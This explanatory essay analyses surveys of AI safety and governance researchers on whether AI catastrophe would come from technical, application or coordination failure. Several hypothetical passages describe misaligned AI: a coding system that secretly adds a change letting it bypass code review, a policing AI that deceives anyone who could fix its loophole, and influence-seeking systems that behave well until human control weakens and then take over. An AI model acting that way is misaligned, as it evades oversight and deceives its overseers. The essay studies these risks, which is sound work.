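# What surveys show about technical failure and coordination failure as causes of AI catastrophe

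## Technical failure and coordination failure as causes of an AI catastrophe

Many people who work on AI safety and AI governance think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other harm from which humanity never recovers. Several groups have surveyed these researchers since 2020, usually reporting a single probability of catastrophe as the headline result. That figure doesn't show what the respondents expect to go wrong. Suppose two researchers both answer "20%". One expects a company to build a system far more capable than its own engineers before anyone knows how to make such a system reliably do what its developers intend. The other expects engineers to solve that problem, but fears that companies and governments racing each other will ignore the solution, or will fight a war with weapons that AI makes possible. A funder would need to know which of them to believe, because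 technical research can do a lot about the problem that worries the first researcher but little to prevent a war.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) show how much the choice of policy depends on which disaster one expects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of the present course. They rate several possible policies against four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of something bad, such as a stable global tyranny. Under one policy, a US national project, the government races to build advanced AI and to control everyone else's. They rate its misuse risk low and the other three risks high. They rate an internationally agreed halt as low risk for everything except lock-in, which they rate medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and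 they favour the halt. But even a reader who would change half the ratings can see that someone who mainly fears terrorists with biological weapons might find the national project attractive, while someone who mainly fears war or loss of control would want to stop it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competitive deployment may have different causes and require different safeguards, and that their interaction does not justify combining them into one equation.

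### What the terms mean

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's potential value. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed few people. The wording differs between surveys, so readers have to interpret each number using its own survey's wording.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or deployers intended, whatever the reason. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a system to write software and rewards it based on how many of its changes go live. The system learns the goal of getting changes live, which looks much like the goal of writing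 good code during training. Later the company gives it more permissions and less supervision, and it slips in a change that lets it release further code without review.

Misalignment in this sense is a property of the system. It doesn't explain how people came to build and deploy such a system, and accounts of that differ.

*Technical failure* is a catastrophe that happens because nobody knew how to make capable AI systems reliably do what people intend. It could happen even if the leading laboratories cooperated, took decades over the work and ran every test they had. The system could still act against them, because no existing test could distinguish a system with good goals from one that was behaving well only until it could overpower them.

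In an *application failure*, a workable safety method existed, but the people who built or deployed the AI did not use it or used it badly. For example, a laboratory might have a sound test for hidden goals and run it on its small models, but skip it on the large one because the launch date had arrived.

*Coordination failure* is catastrophe that happens because companies, states or other actors could not jointly choose a safer course that most of them would have preferred. For example, three companies might each be willing to spend another year on testing if the other two did the same, but all launch now because none can check what the others are doing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe an incentive not to slow down, since a developer that does so bears the competitive disadvantage itself while the safety benefit goes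 to society at large. The research group AI Impacts adds a slower mechanism, in which competition selects for whatever behaviour survives well and can lead to an outcome that no party wanted. Coordination failure can also happen without misaligned AI, as when two states whose AI systems obey them perfectly blunder into a war that neither wanted.

*Misuse* is deliberate harm by people whose AI does what they ask, as when a model helps a terrorist group develop a pathogen. A model that follows its user more faithfully is also more useful to a malicious user. For this kind of reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. If they are right about current methods, progress in alignment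 could lead a careful respondent to lower their estimate of the risk from technical failure and raise their estimate of the risk from misuse.

A *multipolar scenario* is a future in which many AI systems or AI-using actors compete and none dominates. For instance, thousands of companies might hand their management to AI systems, and any company that kept a human in charge would lose its customers to faster rivals. Such a future could turn out well. A respondent who expects a single system to take over the world very early can assign less probability to coordination failures that grow out of long competition, although the race to build that system may itself be a coordination failure.

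### The skipped safety test

Researchers can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about where application failure belongs. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival, and its safety team has a test that reliably catches dangerous goals but takes four months. The company launches without running the test, the system turns out to be misaligned, and a catastrophe follows.

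There is a decent case for calling this catastrophe a technical failure. An AI with the wrong goal did the damage, and the company skipped the test because it took four months. If further research had cut the test to an afternoon, the company would have run it, even in a race with competitors. On this view, knowing how to make AI safe includes knowing how to do it in a way that is practical for people under pressure.

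This could be called a coordination failure because the necessary knowledge already existed, and both companies would have been better off with an agreement to wait, which they didn't have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports this reading, since it describes racing as involving putting risk reduction second to arriving first. The paper also shows how easily application failure is overlooked. It treats a technical understanding of alignment and the use of that understanding in every frontier AI system as one achievement, and argues that even this would remove only one of several independent catastrophic risks. That may well be right, but understanding alignment and applying that understanding everywhere are separate steps, and the company with the four-month test has managed only the first.

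The same catastrophe could also happen without a race. A company with no close rival could skip the test because its managers did not believe the safety team. "Coordination failure" seems the wrong name for this, since an agreement with other companies would have changed nothing, and "technical failure" is not obviously better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a separate category, organisational failure, which fits. If a questionnaire has no such category, each respondent has to choose how to classify the scenario, and two people with identical expectations may choose differently.

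### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues have a different purpose, to group harms that similar countermeasures could address. They therefore sort harms by features such as which party, if any, has bad intent.

- Misuse: a user deliberately instructs the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is very broad here and covers even biases that training has built into the system.
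- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without knowing it. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems acting on one another, with no single agent at fault.

Technical failure and application failure have no areas of their own in this scheme. Both would normally fall under misalignment, because Shah and colleagues hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, and a model with a bad goal looks the same whether nobody had a test for it or somebody skipped the test. They also define misuse more narrowly than the everyday word. A developer that used its own AI to seize power would not be acting against the developer's intent, so this would not count as misuse, and under the definitions it fits none of the other areas either. This gap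 does not contradict the scheme, since Shah and colleagues state that the areas are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

Coordination failure mostly falls under structural risks, but a harm is structural only if a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. For the company with the three-month lead, the disaster counts as misalignment if an aligned version of its one system would have averted it. If the rival would have launched its own untested system a month later, fixing the leader's system would only have delayed the disaster, which then begins to look structural. The classification therefore depends on what the rival would have done, which cannot be observed.

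Shah and colleagues also warn of a competitive race to the bottom on safety and want shared standards to prevent it. They consider severe mistakes most plausible in settings like the military, where competitive pressure could lead people to deploy AI despite the risk. They leave structural risks out of their technical plan because these often call for new norms or institutions, which a single developer is poorly placed to create.

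Other authors divide the subject differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many of these schemes, including one with four categories: malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The skipped test could fall under any of the last three. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible: humans who use AI as a tool, the AI system itself, or the interactions of a complex system. It also notes that systemic pressures can amplify individual failures, which fairly describes what happened with the company's skipped test.

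### Three kinds of survey question

Survey authors have asked about causes in three main ways, and each handles the skipped test differently.

A *counterfactual question* asks how much lower the risk would be if one thing were different. For example, a survey could ask, "How likely is an existential catastrophe that a huge effort in technical safety research would have prevented?" To answer, respondents have to imagine a world with the extra research and decide whether hurried companies would use the results. Respondents who think the companies wouldn't use them will not count a catastrophe caused by a skipped test.

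A *conditional share* is the probability a respondent gives to one scenario, assuming that an AI catastrophe has happened. An example question is "Suppose that AI has caused an existential catastrophe. How likely is it that the catastrophe came about through war?" If the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, one person's shares should add up to 100%. The shares don't measure the total risk. A respondent who gives war a 30% share is giving a 6% probability to an AI catastrophe through war if they put the total risk at 20%, but 0.3% if they put it at 1%. The shares also depend heavily on which scenarios the survey lists.

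With *separate ratings*, respondents judge each risk on a list by itself. They might be asked, "How likely is competition between AI developers to cause catastrophic harm in the next five years?" and then, "How likely is misaligned AI to do so?" Saeri and colleagues used a more detailed form, in which experts spread 100 percentage points for each risk over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Because the experts did not divide points between risks, they could count a catastrophe that followed from a skipped safety test under both competition and misalignment. The ratings therefore can't be added up into a total. The definitions make this double counting natural, since they describe competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. The "catastrophic" level starts far below extinction, at more than a million deaths or, for financial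 loss, 100 billion dollars.

### Mean and median

Survey authors summarize the answers to each question in one or two figures. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size.

If five people put the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is 10% and the mean is a little over 25%, higher than four of the five estimates. If the most worried person's estimate fell to 30%, the mean would drop to about 13% and the median would not change. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are prone to this gap between mean and median. When most answers are low, none can be more than a few points below the median, because a probability can't be less than zero, but a pessimist's answer can be 80 points above it. The median is a better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, though the mean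 also reflects how worried a minority is.

Medians of conditional shares can mislead because they need not add up to 100%. Suppose three people each divide 100% among war, misuse and takeover by misaligned AI, and each gives 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the others. Each scenario then has a mean share of about 33% but a median share of 10%, so the means add up to 100% and the medians to 30%. Someone who saw only the medians might conclude that the group largely agrees that all three scenarios are unlikely, when each member is fairly confident in a different one.

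## The 2021 survey that asked about missing research and about unintended AI behaviour

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on the long-term risks of AI. He published the 44 replies in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). One question was about catastrophes caused by humanity doing too little technical safety research, and the other was about catastrophes caused by AI systems doing something their deployers did not intend. Since the same people answered both, the answers give some idea of how much of the risk from unintended behaviour each person expected more research to remove. The respondents' comments show that the rest of that risk should not be treated as the risk from bad coordination.

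The survey came out of an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) had estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Bensinger replied that this amounted to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe would happen, which seemed far too high to him. He also repeated his 2017 claim that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%. Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, offered to bet against him. Carlsmith said the claim did not fit his evidence about researchers outside MIRI, and that he would like to see public data, especially data that separated the factors behind each person's estimate.

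Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the foundation Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley passed the questions on to colleagues who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. The figure of 117 is partly guesswork. At OpenAI, for instance, the questions went into an 85-person chat channel with a request that only people who fitted the description answer, and the total relies on one person's estimate of how many members fitted it. Of the 44 people who replied, 27 named an employer, and none named DeepMind.

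### The two questions

Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", but they gave different causes. The *research question* gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the *behaviour question* gave it as AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Neither question specified a date by which this would happen.

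Bensinger didn't give a number for "drastically". In the discussion that followed, he said he would count the loss of a tenth of all the galaxies humanity could ever reach, while another participant understood an existential catastrophe as one that leaves very little of humanity's potential. A respondent who answered 20% to both questions found the phrase confusing because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been far better or the destruction of the world. The respondent tried to choose an answer between those two meanings.

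Three notes came with the questions. Note A defined technical AI safety research as work aimed at finding ways to make very capable AI dependably good for the world in the long run. This definition is broader than getting AI to follow instructions, and at least two respondents made use of that breadth. Note B described the world that respondents should compare with ours. Note C explained why there were two questions. Bensinger had originally planned to ask only the research question, but Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, proposed adding something like the behaviour question. According to Note C, the answers might differ because someone could expect misaligned AI to remain a serious danger even after a major research effort.

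### Ten thousand researchers with 200 years

Any AI catastrophe might have gone differently if somebody had known more, so a question about whether there was "not enough" research needs a comparison. Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours, except that civilisation puts a huge effort into technical AI safety. As an example, he suggested that people might learn to run emulations of human brains on computers. Ten thousand top researchers, well managed and well coordinated, could then work on safety for 200 years as they experienced it and finish well before anyone built AGI. Respondents were to assume that the emulation technology changed nothing else about the world. He ruled out a more extreme comparison, with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

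Suppose a respondent imagines a hundred possible futures and thinks that AI doing something unintended ruins thirty of them. If adding the two million researcher-years would make twenty of those thirty turn out well, the respondent should answer 20% to the research question and 30% to the behaviour question. Misaligned AI would still ruin the other ten. In this kind of case, which Note C describes, subtracting the first answer from the second gives the misalignment risk that would remain even after an enormous amount of research.

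Several respondents found it hard to imagine the extra research without other changes to the world. A technical researcher who answered 25% and 30% (in each pair here the research answer comes first) argued that the two numbers should be close. A civilisation that pauses everything for a massive research project must be very willing to give up some competitiveness, and this slack would by itself remove the vast majority of the risk. Read strictly, Note B rules out this inference, because it includes the emulations so that the research gets done without any other change to the world. But the same note also describes a world in which "we" make a huge civilisational effort, and it is hard to picture humanity doing that while its companies race each other as fast as before. If the slack comes with the research, answers to the research question reflect the benefits of patience as well as knowledge.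 The respondent who found "drastically less" confusing similarly worried that a world making so great a technical effort would probably do far more about governance and ethics too.

A respondent at OpenAI answered 15% to the question about missing research and 30% to the one about unintended behaviour, but thought it was unclear when research ends. The ten thousand researchers might spend their 200 years building the first AGI, or they might write a blueprint for the people who build it, who "may or may not actually follow the blueprint". The respondent assumed they would write a blueprint. If the researchers built the AGI themselves, the respondent's answer to the research question would also have been about 30%.

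Another respondent, at MIRI, answered 50% and 70% while imagining alignment research that was much better than in our world but well short of an ideal civilisational effort. A forum reader who tried the questions before the results came out answered 2.5% to the research question on his first reading, and 4% after reading Note B. He thought that researchers with 200 years to work would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems were not technical, and would end up doing political science.

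### What the pairs of answers show

The mean answers were about 30% for the question about missing research and 40% for the question about unintended AI behaviour, and the medians were 20% and 30%. These figures exclude one respondent who gave ranges, 10–50% and 10–90%, and objected that something "pathological" seemed to happen when answering such questions.

The other 43 people disagreed widely. On the research question, sixteen of them gave 10% or lower and eleven gave 50% or higher, with answers ranging from about 2% to about 98%. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* later reported that some researchers in the survey gave less than a 5% chance of serious risks from misalignment and others more than 95%. That is accurate, though only two people answered below 5% on the behaviour question and only two answered above 95%.

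Bensinger also published a spreadsheet of the anonymised answers, which makes it possible to calculate each respondent's *within-person gap* (the behaviour answer minus the research answer). The gap was positive for 29 people, zero for nine and negative for five. The mean gap was 10 percentage points but the median was only 5, so the typical respondent's two answers were closer together than one would guess from the published medians of 20% and 30%.

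Of the 43 respondents, 25 gave two answers within 5 points of each other. Twelve had gaps of 20 points or more. The five largest gaps make up half of the sum of all the gaps, and without those five respondents, the mean gap would be a little under 6 points.

Averages for different groups of respondents look like this:

| Respondents | Number | Mean, research question | Mean, behaviour question | Mean gap | Median gap |
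|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single numbers | 43 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Technical safety researchers only | 26 | 34% | 42% | 8 points | 5 points |
| Governance or strategy researchers only | 10 | 19% | 32% | 13 points | 3 points |
| People who said they worked at MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 2 points |
| Everyone except those five | 38 | 25% | 35% | 10 points | 5 points |

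The mean gap is 13 points for governance researchers and 8 for technical researchers, but this is little evidence that people who study institutions are more inclined to expect them to fail even when the science is done. The median gap is smaller for governance researchers, and three of the ten account for about four fifths of their group's total. One of those three added that, on the most plausible narrow reading of the behaviour question, their answer would have been 15% instead of 50%. Using 15% would reduce the governance group's mean gap to about 9 points.

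A gap of 5 points is also small compared with how unsure people were of their answers. One CHAI researcher reported answers to the nearest 3 points, but said that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could shift them by tens of points. A governance researcher who answered 10% to both questions admitted to not thinking too hard about the difference between them. The gap may well be steadier than either answer, because a gloomy mood would probably raise both and leave the difference roughly the same. But nobody asked the same people again a month later, so there is no way to check.

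### The reasons people gave for their gaps

All five people with the largest gaps left comments, and their reasons have surprisingly little in common.

The largest gap was between one respondent's answers of 20% and 90%. This respondent thought that enough technical research is "necessary but not sufficient" and that humanity needs a major effort on a far wider range of things, but didn't name them in the comment.

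A technical researcher at MIRI answered 26% and 66% and listed several possibilities that could account for the 40-point gap. Researchers might solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive system might apply the solution badly or not at all, which would be an application failure. Alignment might always make systems less capable, in which case competition would lead to disaster, a coordination failure. Or solving alignment might be impossible, which would be a technical failure. The respondent did not say how much of the gap each possibility explained.

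The other respondent with a 40-point gap, a governance researcher at FHI, answered 10% and 50%. The respondent suspected that the 50% was somewhat vacuous because it covered cases such as nobody ever building very advanced AI that broadly aims at what people want. A nearly ideal future may require such AI. Without it, the future falls far short of what it could have been, and the AI that does exist is, in a trivial sense, not doing what people want. The respondent's narrower answer was 15%, which reduces the gap to 5 points.

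A governance researcher at Open Philanthropy who answered 15% and 50% was thinking that human preferences might be so incoherent, and so dependent on the path people happen to take, that no good outcome was ever available. An AI could only mould those preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them. Neither ten thousand researchers nor a treaty could help with that. The respondent was unsure whether this was a central example of what the question meant.

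The last of the five, also at Open Philanthropy, answered 20% and 50% because work related to deployment seemed really important and did not seem to be technical research. This at least resembles application failure. It is hard to tell how much of the deployment work would need companies to cooperate, rather than just one company to run its own safety team properly.

Among the people who account for half of the total gap, only one mentioned competition, as one possibility among several. The survey had an optional comment box and no list of causes, so a respondent who didn't mention competition may still have thought it important. Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities were more likely to leave substantive comments, so the comments overrepresent pessimists.

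Some respondents with small gaps gave clearer explanations. An FHI governance researcher who answered 10% and 12% explained that the builders of AGI might ignore the advice of safety researchers, even if those researchers had solved every technical problem. This respondent counted the resulting catastrophe, like that of the company that skips its four-month safety test, under the behaviour question only. A CHAI researcher who answered 68% and 63% counted this kind of failure under the research question. This respondent found it ambiguous whether that question covered failures to apply research, but decided to include cases in which some people do enough safety research and others don't know about it, don't care or apply it wrongly. The two respondents might expect exactly the same events, but the first has a positive gap and the second a negative one, at least partly because they classified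 such failures differently.

The word "intended" also caused problems. An FHI technical researcher answered 48% to the research question and 56% to the behaviour question, but read the second as being about AI systems doing things that are bad for the future as a whole. Deployers may want things that would make the future worse, so an AI that disobeys them could be an improvement. Taking the question literally, this respondent would have answered 38%, which is 10 points below their research answer instead of 8 above it. A MIRI respondent answered 98% and 96% and expected many deployers not to care what their systems did. They still counted the resulting deaths as unintended because they assumed that deployers would, in the back of their minds, have expected something other than instant death. Without that assumption, their behaviour answer would have been about 85%.

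### Why the gap does not measure coordination risk

The comments show that many things besides coordination can contribute to the gap. The questions themselves also have a problem, which would remain even if everyone had read them the same way.

The behaviour question excludes all harm from AI that does what its deployers want. It therefore leaves out a war between two states whose AI systems obey them, however badly the war ruins the future, and a small group using obedient AI to make itself a permanent dictatorship. The research question can cover such cases, but only where a huge technical effort would have prevented them. Most respondents probably left them out of both answers. If so, the survey misses some of the clearest coordination failures, and subtracting one answer from the other cannot measure them.

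When a respondent included coordination failures in the research answer, the gap (the behaviour answer minus the research answer) became smaller. One technical researcher answered 10% for research and 5% for behaviour. The research answer was higher because coordination failures could lead to an astronomical loss of value, and a truly massive research effort might be able to fix them by purely technical means. The respondent's examples included nuclear war, climate change and resistance to authoritarian rule. If this person became more worried about coordination, the research answer would rise but the behaviour answer would not, so the gap would fall further below zero. Anyone using the gap to measure coordination risk would wrongly conclude that the respondent had become less worried.

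That respondent also shows that the research question covers some risks that the behaviour question does not. Five people gave the research question the higher probability, which would be inconsistent if the behaviour question covered all the same risks. Another of the five, who answered 73% to the research question and 70% to the behaviour question, explained that some existential risks from AI have technical solutions but are not alignment problems.

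Amounts can therefore cancel out in the gap between the two answers. For example, a respondent might assign 12% to catastrophes that involve unintended behaviour and that research would have prevented, 8% to those that involve unintended behaviour but that research would not have prevented, and 3% to those in which the AI behaves as intended but research would still have helped. This respondent would answer 15% to the question about research and 20% to the question about behaviour. The gap is 5 points, although the respondent puts 8% on misalignment that research would not fix.

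Coordination failure can also cause catastrophes that don't appear in the gap because both answers include them. Suppose every leading laboratory would like to spend three more years on alignment research, which would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but none dares to while the others press on. One of them then releases a system that is misaligned because nobody did the research, and it causes a catastrophe. This counts in full under the research question, since more research would have prevented it, and in full under the behaviour question, since the AI did something unintended. The answer to a counterfactual question can show what would have averted a disaster without showing why it was absent, which in this case was the race between laboratories. A funder could reasonably address either the lack of research or the race.

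The gap between the two answers gives a rough measure of how much respondents trusted research to deal with misalignment. For the median respondent, the research answer was 83% of the behaviour answer. If most people used the questions roughly as Note C intended, the typical respondent thought that an enormous research effort would remove most of the danger from AI that does not do what its deployers want. This counts against the idea that these specialists mostly regarded alignment as solved in principle and blocked only by careless companies. The result is much less useful for deciding what to fund, because two million researcher-years is far more work than any donor could buy. Someone might expect that much research to remove nearly all of the danger but expect a hundred extra researchers to remove almost none.

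### Who answered, and how far to trust the levels

The response rate was 38%, so the respondents may differ considerably from the people who did not respond. The recipients were also a selected group, because people who think AI poses little danger seldom choose careers in preventing it. When *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* (2023) cited the results, a reader objected that surveys of people at AI laboratories who work on long-term AI have obvious selection effects, and that nobody should cite them without a warning. This objection is stronger against the percentages than against the gaps between them, because a group could contain too many pessimists and still be fairly typical in how much it expects research to help.

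MIRI's staff are known for their pessimism, and the five who identified themselves gave far higher answers than the rest of the sample. Bensinger checked whether his colleagues there had answered out of loyalty. They made up about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were not heavily overrepresented. However, some of the 17 people who named no employer may also work at MIRI. Leaving out the five lowers both means by about 5 points and leaves the mean gap at 10.

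Bensinger also warned that he might have influenced the answers himself. Respondents who had followed the forum argument might have anchored on the numbers in it, and some might have wanted to please a survey author they knew was worried about AI. A reader suggested instead that the highest answers came from a few people who had misread the questions as conditional and estimated how bad things would be *if* humanity did too little research. Someone replied that at least one person in the field sincerely held probabilities that high.

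Another survey gives a further reason for caution about the levels. The chance of any existential catastrophe from AI must be at least as high as the chance of one from AI that disobeys its deployers. Yet *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which covers a 2020 survey of a partly overlapping community, reports a median of 10% for any such catastrophe, a third of Bensinger's median for the narrower risk. It is much more likely that the two surveys reached different people and worded their questions differently than that people became three times as worried in nine months.

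### Bensinger's failed prediction

The results fell well short of Bensinger's 2017 claim. Nineteen respondents worked at one of the organisations he had named and described themselves as technical or governance researchers. Eleven of them (58%) answered the research question with a probability above 10%, whereas he had expected at least 80% to do so. Among those who did technical research, ten out of fifteen (67%) did. Bensinger published the comparison himself. He attributed the result partly to changes in the field since 2017, but he also took it as a reason to doubt that his claim had ever been true.

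Bensinger's claim that 80% of researchers would say "more than 10%" was wrong, but the spreadsheet shows that five of the eight who fell short had answered exactly 10%. If he had said "10% or more", the claim would have passed, with sixteen out of nineteen, or 84%. People like round numbers when they are unsure, and ten of the 43 respondents gave exactly 10% for the research question, so the result was bound to depend heavily on whether exactly 10% counted. MIRI's researchers also raised the share considerably, since all five of them cleared the threshold but only six of the other fourteen did. Carlsmith's impression that researchers outside MIRI were less worried than Bensinger supposed is therefore fairly well supported.

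### Later surveys

No one seems to have asked the two questions again. When a reader asked Bensinger whether he or MIRI planned more surveys of this kind, he said this was a one-off. That is a pity, because the field has grown and changed so much since 2021 that these answers can't represent what safety researchers think now.

Others have since surveyed or interviewed the same community for different purposes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes itself as similar to Bensinger's work, but it consists of 17 semi-structured interviews about the strategic landscape of AI safety. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, mainly about their personalities and views on the field, in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

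The most similar survey is *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023), an April 2023 survey of the staff of Conjecture, a company that works on alignment. It collected 23 responses. Staff first gave the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. They then gave the probability that AI would cause such an outcome for any reason, including people using it to do harm. The median was 70% for the first question and 80% for the second, and the means were 59% and 71%.

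Conjecture's questions, unlike Bensinger's, are nested, so every catastrophe that counts under the narrower question also counts under the broader one. The difference between the answers is therefore the probability of a catastrophe from AI that people had not lost control of. The mean answers differ by about 12 points, though a few people skipped a question, so the two averages don't cover exactly the same staff. This difference doesn't measure coordination risk, because a race that ends with humans losing control counts under the narrower question. Neither question mentions research, so the answers can't show how much of the risk of losing control Conjecture's staff thought better science would prevent.

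## The 2020 survey that divided AI catastrophe among six scenarios

Bensinger's two questions left out most of the harm that people could do with AI that obeys them. An earlier survey, which Clarke and colleagues ran in August 2020, included it. They told respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and asked how likely it was that each of five scenarios was the one that happened. A sixth option covered everything else. The answers are therefore probabilities conditional on a catastrophe having occurred.

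Clarke and colleagues wrote to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers at organisations including MIRI, CHAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy. Of these, 75 replied, a response rate of 56%, compared with 38% for Bensinger's survey. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts, so evidence of this kind was scarce for years.

The survey team wanted to know which AI catastrophe scenarios leading researchers believed. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the original scenarios. Critics had since attacked these, and others had proposed alternatives, mostly in informal blog posts that nobody had examined very closely.

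### The scenarios

In the *dominant-AI scenario*, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world, and the future then contains very little that people value. Clarke and colleagues labelled this scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book. They later thought the label was probably a mistake, because the book describes many other scenarios.

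In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argued that catastrophe probably won't look like this, and described a two-part story instead. Clarke and colleagues made each part a separate scenario.

Part 1 is the *measurable-goals scenario*. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an article about the survey, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a robot policeman built to reduce the crime rate. It might make crimes very hard to report, and then deceive anyone who could close the loophole. As such systems take over more of society, the official figures look fine while people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.

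Part 2 is the *influence-seeking scenario*. Christiano compares the training of AI systems to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. An AI system that seeks influence has reason to behave well at first, because good behavior gives it control of important resources. Then some shock weakens human control, many systems stop cooperating at about the same time, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence.

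The *war scenario* is a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI. The immediate cause of the catastrophe is a deliberate human act, such as firing nuclear weapons. For instance, a country might attack a rival that it expects to gain a decisive military lead from AI. The *misuse scenario* is a catastrophe that one or more actors cause by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind. Examples include terrorists using an AI-designed pathogen and a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent forever.

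None of the five named scenarios is specifically about competition, although a race between companies or states could lead to any of them. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* (Clarke, 2022) later gave a longer list that includes "value erosion", in which competition shapes the future so strongly that humanity ends up powerless without ever explicitly losing control to AI systems. This seems a clear case of coordination failure, but a respondent who expected it in 2020 would have had to choose a named scenario that fit poorly or put it under "other".

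### Similar averages from people who disagreed

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". The mean was between 15% and 18% for each named scenario and 25% for "other".

Hardly any respondents can have considered all the scenarios about equally likely, though. Of the respondents, 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. A quarter of the answers for the dominant-AI scenario were 5% or less, and another quarter were 20% or more.

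If six respondents each gave 50% to a different option and 10% to each of the other five, every option would have a median of 10% and a mean of almost 17%. These are close to the real figures for the named scenarios. The six answers for each option would differ from their mean by an average of 11 percentage points. Among the real respondents, this average difference was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if the respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option.

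An option's median does not depend on how high its supporters' answers are, so the survey's six medians add up to only 70% to 82.5%. For the same reason, the medians for the dominant-AI, measurable-goals and influence-seeking scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%, although the median of respondents' own totals for these three was 50%. The 50% figure better reflects how much of the risk a typical respondent attributed to misaligned AI.

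The means should add up to 100%, but their total is probably a little higher. Five are between 15% and 18%, and "other" is 25%, so they would total 100% only if all five were exactly 15%. One likely reason is that Clarke and colleagues asked respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Each mean therefore covers a somewhat different group of people, and those who have spent more time on a scenario are probably more inclined to take it seriously.

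When Bensinger asked whether answers to different scenarios were strongly correlated, Clarke replied that he saw only weak correlations. If respondents had fallen into two clear camps, one worried about misaligned AI and the other about what humans will do with AI, the correlations would have been strong, and people who gave a high probability to one misalignment scenario would have tended to give high probabilities to the other two. However, some negative correlation is unavoidable when six answers must add up to 100% (about −0.2 on average if all six vary equally), so weak correlations are limited evidence of how respondents' views are related.

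Alexander, who discussed the full paper before it was public, reported that governance people were slightly more worried about war and misuse, and technical people slightly more worried about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. From the graphs, he estimated the difference at roughly 10% against 15%. This would make sense if people choose a field because of what worries them, or come to worry about what they study. The difference between professions is small compared with the disagreement among individuals.

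Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers. The median self-rating was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

### Falling confidence in the dominant-AI scenario

Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their estimate for the dominant-AI scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn against concluding that these respondents stopped believing in sudden jumps in AI capability. They may have come to think that something else will happen first.

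A scenario's conditional share can also fall when its risk has not changed. Suppose a researcher in 2015 put the chance of catastrophe from a single dominant AI at 5% and the chance of any other AI catastrophe at 1%. The dominant AI's share would be 83%. If by 2020 the researcher had read about four new scenarios and raised the 1% to 5%, but left the estimate for a dominant AI unchanged, its share would fall to 50%. This probably happened to some extent, since almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey.

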